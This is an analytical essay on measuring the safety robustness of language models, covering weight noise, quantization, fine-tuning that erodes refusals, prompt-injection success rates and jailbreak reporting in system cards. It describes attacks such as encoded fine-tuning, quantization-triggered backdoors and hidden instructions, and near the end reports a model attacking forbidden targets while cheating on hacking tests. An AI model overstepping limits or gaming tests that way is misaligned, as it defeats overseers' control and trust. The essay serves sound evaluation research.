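Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the true maximum, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. However, they did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the scores probably overstate the danger that gpt-oss adds to what was already available. The estimate also holds only for the methods of 2025. A developer can't recall published weights, and anyone can apply better methods to them later.

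Few developers have followed this example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release tests with adversarial fine-tuning. They add that fine-tuning is only one form of tampering, and that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant training against deliberate use of other forms, such as pruning, merging models and rounding weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) requires any safeguard in a published model to survive adversarial fine-tuning before it is called robust, and notes that as few as ten unrelated training examples have undone leading unlearning methods.

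## Which measure supports which safety claim

Suppose a developer finds that random changes to a model barely weaken its safety on average, which is what a good averaged-neighborhood score means. The developer concludes that the model will stay safe when it changes in use. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Random perturbations do little damage.
2. The changes that happen in use follow the same distribution as the sampled ones.
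3. Too few changes will happen to hit a rare failure.
4. The score measures the harm that matters.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows from simple arithmetic. Let *A* be the share of sampled perturbations that make the model fail, and *N* the number of changes that will happen in use. Then

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \le N A .$$

If *A* is 1 in 10,000 and the model changes once, it stays safe with a probability of at least 99.99%. If it changes 10,000 times, the upper bound on the probability that it becomes unsafe reaches 100%, so the bound no longer guarantees any level of safety.

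### When a good average hides damage

The formula requires a share of failures, but the score is an average amount of damage. If no perturbation makes the model safer, the score sets an upper limit on that share, because the share of perturbations that do damage of at least *t* is at most the average damage divided by *t*. Qwen2.5-7B meets this condition because it refused every AdvBench request without noise, so noise could not make it safer. Its noisy copies refused at least 90% of requests on average, so at most 20% of the copies can have lost half or more of their refusals.

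The average effect of a set of perturbations can be close to zero even when single perturbations have large effects, because those that make the model safer cancel the harmful ones. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested a version of Llama-3.2-3B with weights rounded to 4 bits and six copies with random weight changes of the same size as the rounding error. Compared with the original model, the six copies' rates of complying with jailbreak prompts changed by between −7.3 and +6.5 percentage points, but the average change was only −1.1 points. The 4-bit version complied 10.3 points less often than the original.

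That version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not simply safer. Rounding had the opposite effect on another model, Qwen2.5-3B. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. The random copies of this model shifted by 0.4 points on average.

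### Changes that nobody selects

Real changes resemble the sampled ones when hardware faults occur at random and the test samples the same kind of fault. The match doesn't have to be exact. If every change is at most *K* times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *K* times *A*, the failure rate in the test. This weaker condition fails for an attacker who always makes one particular change, because continuous noise has zero probability of producing exactly that change. *K* is then infinite, so *A* puts no limit on the failure rate in use, however low *A* is.

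Rounding error is less random than a hardware fault, since the weights and the rounding method determine it completely. But ordinarily nobody chooses the error for its effect on refusals. Kaya found that this effect was much as expected from the linear case. Reversing the sign of the error reversed the estimated shift in both models, and a larger error produced a larger shift. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error and not just on its size.

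That conclusion is right, but it doesn't show that rounding is an unusual kind of perturbation. The shifts of Llama's six random copies had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the shift from rounding was less than two standard deviations from their mean. Kaya's confidence intervals come from resampling prompts, so they don't account for variation between random copies. Six copies are too few to tell whether rounding differs from random perturbation. Either way, the average over random copies doesn't show what will happen to the one version that a developer ships.

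A developer can avoid the inference by comparing each compressed version with the original on the same prompts. Testing just how well a model predicts ordinary text can miss a shift. When Kaya applied only half of Llama's rounding error, these predictions hardly changed, but the model complied 5.8 points less often. The number of bits is also a poor guide, because a popular 4-bit format from llama.cpp shifted neither model. The comparison should also include an 8-bit version. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate, so individual changed verdicts are weak evidence of harm.

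An attacker can also exploit rounding. Kaya cites work in which researchers built models that behaved well at full precision but badly once a user rounded the weights. Rounding is routine for the user, but whoever published the weights chose them so that rounding would cause the bad behavior.

### How training selects a direction

Fine-tuning needs no attacker to leave the sampled distribution, because every training step follows a gradient. Let *g*<sub>S</sub> be the gradient of the safety loss and *g*<sub>T</sub> the gradient of the loss on the new task. A short step of length *e* against *g*<sub>T</sub> changes the safety loss by about

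$$-e\,\|g_S\|\cos\varphi ,$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is negative, improving at the task makes the model less safe. In a model with 7.6 billion weights, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.00001 in magnitude. A task gradient with a cosine of −0.01 would still look almost perpendicular to the safety gradient, but each step would do about 870 times as much damage as a typical random step of the same length.

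The gap between random noise and fine-tuning widens with more steps. Random steps partly cancel, so 1,000 of them typically move the weights only about 32 times as far along the safety gradient as one step. If the cosine stayed at −0.01, 1,000 training steps would move the weights 1,000 times as far as one, and the ratio of 870 would grow to about 28,000. Real gradients change during training, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show that a tiny, accidental conflict between a task and safety is enough to make random noise a bad model of fine-tuning.

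Springer and colleagues cite two observations that fit this account. In some experiments, refusals dropped sharply within five training steps, whereas accidental overlap with random directions would cause a gradual decline. In others, changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect.

Choosing fine-tuning data carefully only partly protects refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compares models fine-tuned on 100 random harmless examples with models fine-tuned on the 100 whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The low-conflict examples led to fewer successful attacks but still broke refusals. The paper concludes that conflicting gradients affect how severe the damage is, but that generic drift during fine-tuning is enough to disrupt refusals. This drift isn't random, however, because even low-conflict examples move the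 weights along a gradient. To separate the effects of fine-tuning drift and random drift, researchers would have to move the same models equally far in random directions. The safety-basin experiments suggest that random movement would have very little effect.

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can't keep those models safe just by screening the training data for harmful text. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity filters can catch openly harmful examples but tend to miss examples whose text is harmless but that still weaken safety. Attackers can also exploit this gap. Wang and colleagues describe an attack that encodes harmful requests and replies so that every training example looks innocent.

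### Does noise limit the damage from fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the damage from Gaussian noise is an upper bound on the damage from benign fine-tuning. If that were true, a good average score under noise would support a safety claim about benignly fine-tuned models.

Their argument starts by splitting the damage in two. Let *S* be the benchmark score, θ<sub>0</sub> the original weights, θ<sub>1</sub> the fine-tuned weights and ε the noise. Then

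$$S(\theta_0)-\mathbb{E}[S(\theta_1+\varepsilon)] = \big(S(\theta_0)-\mathbb{E}[S(\theta_0+\varepsilon)]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[S(\theta_0+\varepsilon)]-\mathbb{E}[S(\theta_1+\varepsilon)]\big).$$

The first bracket is the damage from noise alone, and randomized smoothing limits the second. Chen and colleagues observe that both brackets shrink toward zero as the average score under noise approaches 1. This is true for a fixed fine-tuning distance, but the score has to be extremely close to 1. Their short harmful fine-tuning run moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights by 0.071, about 24 times the noise level of 0.003 per weight. To guarantee even half of the score at that distance, the average failure rate under noise would have to be about 1 in 10<sup>123</sup>, which no experiment could establish.

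The claim about benign fine-tuning depends on experiments and on the informal argument that training meant to improve a model harms it less than random noise does. But the training loss measures performance only on the new data, so it does not protect the model's old abilities.

The experiments on a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights contradict a literal bound. The longest fine-tuning run damaged the ordinary version of this model more than noise about 100 times as large did.

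A weaker version of the claim is that training methods that help a model withstand noise also help it withstand fine-tuning. The rankings of the six methods by loss after the longest noise and by loss after the longest fine-tuning have a correlation of only about 0.5. With so few methods, that could easily be due to chance.

The small model also never learned to refuse, but Qwen2.5-7B did. For that model, Chen and colleagues use "benign fine-tuning" to mean only further training on data similar to the original. The term covers the long-context version, whose direction was about as safe as random noise, but not training on Alpaca, which they call "normal fine-tuning".

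The claim is therefore plausible for a developer who continues training on similar data, including safety data, but poorly supported for customers, whose data usually differ from the original. Chen and colleagues call their work preliminary and ask for tests on much larger models. A useful test would be to fine-tune a model on many harmless datasets and compare the refusals lost each time with those lost under noise of the same length as the fine-tuning update.

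### How many changes, and which harm

A compressed model usually exists in only a few versions, so rare failures among random perturbations matter little to its developer. Rare failures matter more with prompts because people can keep sending them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published with the model, describes tests in which an automated attacker hid instructions in material that the model encountered while using a computer. The attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%), but the two successes were in different scenarios, so it eventually succeeded in two of the 14 scenarios (14%).

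Even a large and representative sample can mislead if the score measures the wrong thing. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies rounding in the memory where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. With this memory rounded to 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 12% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Its average refusal rate across all 320 harmful requests still rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, so by that measure rounding made it safer. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B complied with a fifth of the requests it had originally refused, while its refusal rate fell by only about two percentage points.

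Some of those reversals may be accidental changes near the boundary between refusing and complying, like the ones Kaya saw at 8 bits. The average refusal rate is still the right measure if a developer cares only about the total number of harmful replies, but the share of lost refusals is more informative if certain requests must never succeed. For Gemma-2-9B at 4 bits the choice hardly matters, since the refusal rate was stable and the model lost only 0.4% of its refusals.

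### The case for averages

Averages are the right measure for estimating expected harm, which is the number of uses times the failure rate times the average harm per failure. Suppose people send a service 10 million harmful requests a week, and a new version raises the share of safe replies from 99.5% to 99.6%. That prevents 10,000 harmful replies a week. A search for the worst prompt would probably break both versions and so not show the improvement.

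OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an average of this kind. OpenAI simulated the new model's behavior on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and labeled the results for misaligned behavior, such as using access without clear approval. GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks came from real work, this result is better evidence about everyday coding than results from scenarios invented to trap the model, however many are used. OpenAI cautions that outside customers' tasks differ from its own.

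Random tests also take little compute, need no gradients and are easy to repeat. Two evaluators who use the same model, distribution and judge should get the same result within a known margin of error. An average over a stated distribution doesn't assume which attack people will try, so finding a better attack later doesn't invalidate it. The average can also rank models by how well they withstand ordinary disturbances, as VISAGE tries to do for weight perturbations.

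### When one failure is too many

For catastrophic harm, the average is still the right measure in principle, but it is very hard to estimate. Suppose one harmful reply in a million is catastrophic and does 10 million times as much harm as an ordinary one. Catastrophic replies then account for 91% of the expected harm, but a test that found 1,000 harmful replies would have only a 0.1% chance of including a catastrophic one. It therefore makes more sense to search deliberately for catastrophic failures than to wait for one to appear.

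Open weights strengthen the case for worst-case tests because the developer can't respond to a failure. After a jailbreak technique led to US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic could do this because it runs the model itself. Someone who has downloaded a model can leave out every such filter and, as Kaya notes, remove the safety training directly.

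Attackers need only one success, which also becomes more likely over time. If 100 groups each independently have a 1% chance per year of turning a published model into something dangerous, the chance that none of them succeeds in five years is about 0.7%.

A worst-case standard still has to say how much effort the model must withstand, ideally with a curve showing the cost of failure.

### Matching measures to claims

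| Claim | Measure it needs | Distribution or budget to state |
|---|---|---|
| Survives compression | Direct comparison of each compressed version with the original, including lost refusals | The exact versions that people will use. If these are unknown, a list of likely formats |
| Safe for ordinary users | Average failure rate, plus a forecast of rare failures | Representative prompts and the expected number of uses |
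| Safe after customers' fine-tuning | Tests of the fine-tuned models, reporting the worst datasets as well as the average | Real customer datasets, training settings and several random seeds. Chosen data too, if customers may be malicious |
| Resists a determined attacker | Share of harmful goals that an adaptive attacker achieves, as effort increases | Attempts, money, access and knowledge of the safeguards |
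| Safe as open weights | Most harmful ability that tampering can produce, compared with what people can already get elsewhere | Data, skill and computing power available to outsiders, with a margin for better methods later |

The table does not list random weight noise as sufficient evidence for any safety claim. Testing with it can help a developer choose which compressed versions to test first, or indicate that a model is unusually fragile. It is poorly suited to claims about fine-tuning, attackers or open weights because it doesn't sample the kinds of weight changes that matter in those cases.

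### How laboratories word their claims

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published system cards that mix averages with worst-case results. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of its evidence is an average, the share of a fixed set of attack prompts that each model refuses. The card warns that this comparison puts earlier models at a disadvantage, because attacker models wrote the prompts to break them. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so they test some generalization. A separate post reports another average over chosen attacks, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

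Another test in the card allows an adaptive attacker *n* attempts, and the model passes only if none of them gets unsafe help. OpenAI calls the result the worst-case success rate, although it covers only the attackers in the test.

For instructions hidden in outside material, OpenAI again reports an average per query. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%. If failures were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds would be 19% for Astra and 98% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also gives results for repeated attempts from an outside company, Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. For a user whose software agent reads untrusted email every day, the results for repeated attempts are more informative than the rate per query.

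Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 replies harmlessly to an average of 94.67% of single harmful requests through its API without a system prompt, and 99.53% in its consumer app. The weights are identical, so the average describes a product with particular instructions rather than the model alone.

The results of Anthropic's coding tests depended heavily on the measure used. Fable 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5 against one automated attacker, with 9.3% of attempts succeeding compared with 2.7%, but better against a stronger version of the attacker, at 57% compared with 91%. Adding a safeguard that inspects incoming text greatly reduced the stronger attacker's success rate on Fable 5.1, from 57% to 13% of attempts, but hardly changed whether a persistent attacker got through. With 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios with the safeguard and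 38 without it.

These conditions are severe because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios, which Anthropic points out real attackers usually can't do. In the stronger test without that safeguard, all of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 also went through an older model that answers when a classifier blocks a request, so they are failures of the whole system rather than of Fable 5.1's own replies.

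On deliberate misuse in cybersecurity, Anthropic says that it has searched and "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". It reports that one outside team spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and another ran more than 6,700 prompts. This is a good way to report a worst-case test, because readers can judge how hard people looked. The claim is narrow, since a critical jailbreak has to be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, and effective across many tasks on a model that gives attackers substantial new abilities. Anthropic says it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

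Shorter announcements tend to omit the attack budget and success rate. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic writes that strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow it to offer Fable to all users. That is a claim about determined attackers, but the sentence includes neither detail.

In a test that tempted models to cheat on very hard hacking problems, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on forbidden targets 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Six days after releasing the card, OpenAI made its claim more cautious by clarifying that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

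The companies' safety frameworks handle robustness differently from the system cards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its Critical level for cybersecurity by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The definition doesn't set an attack budget that safeguards must withstand. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that a forthcoming model had reached this level, it increased the robustness testing of its safeguards. Anthropic rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easy they are to find. Two models that both fail a worst-case test can therefore get different ratings.
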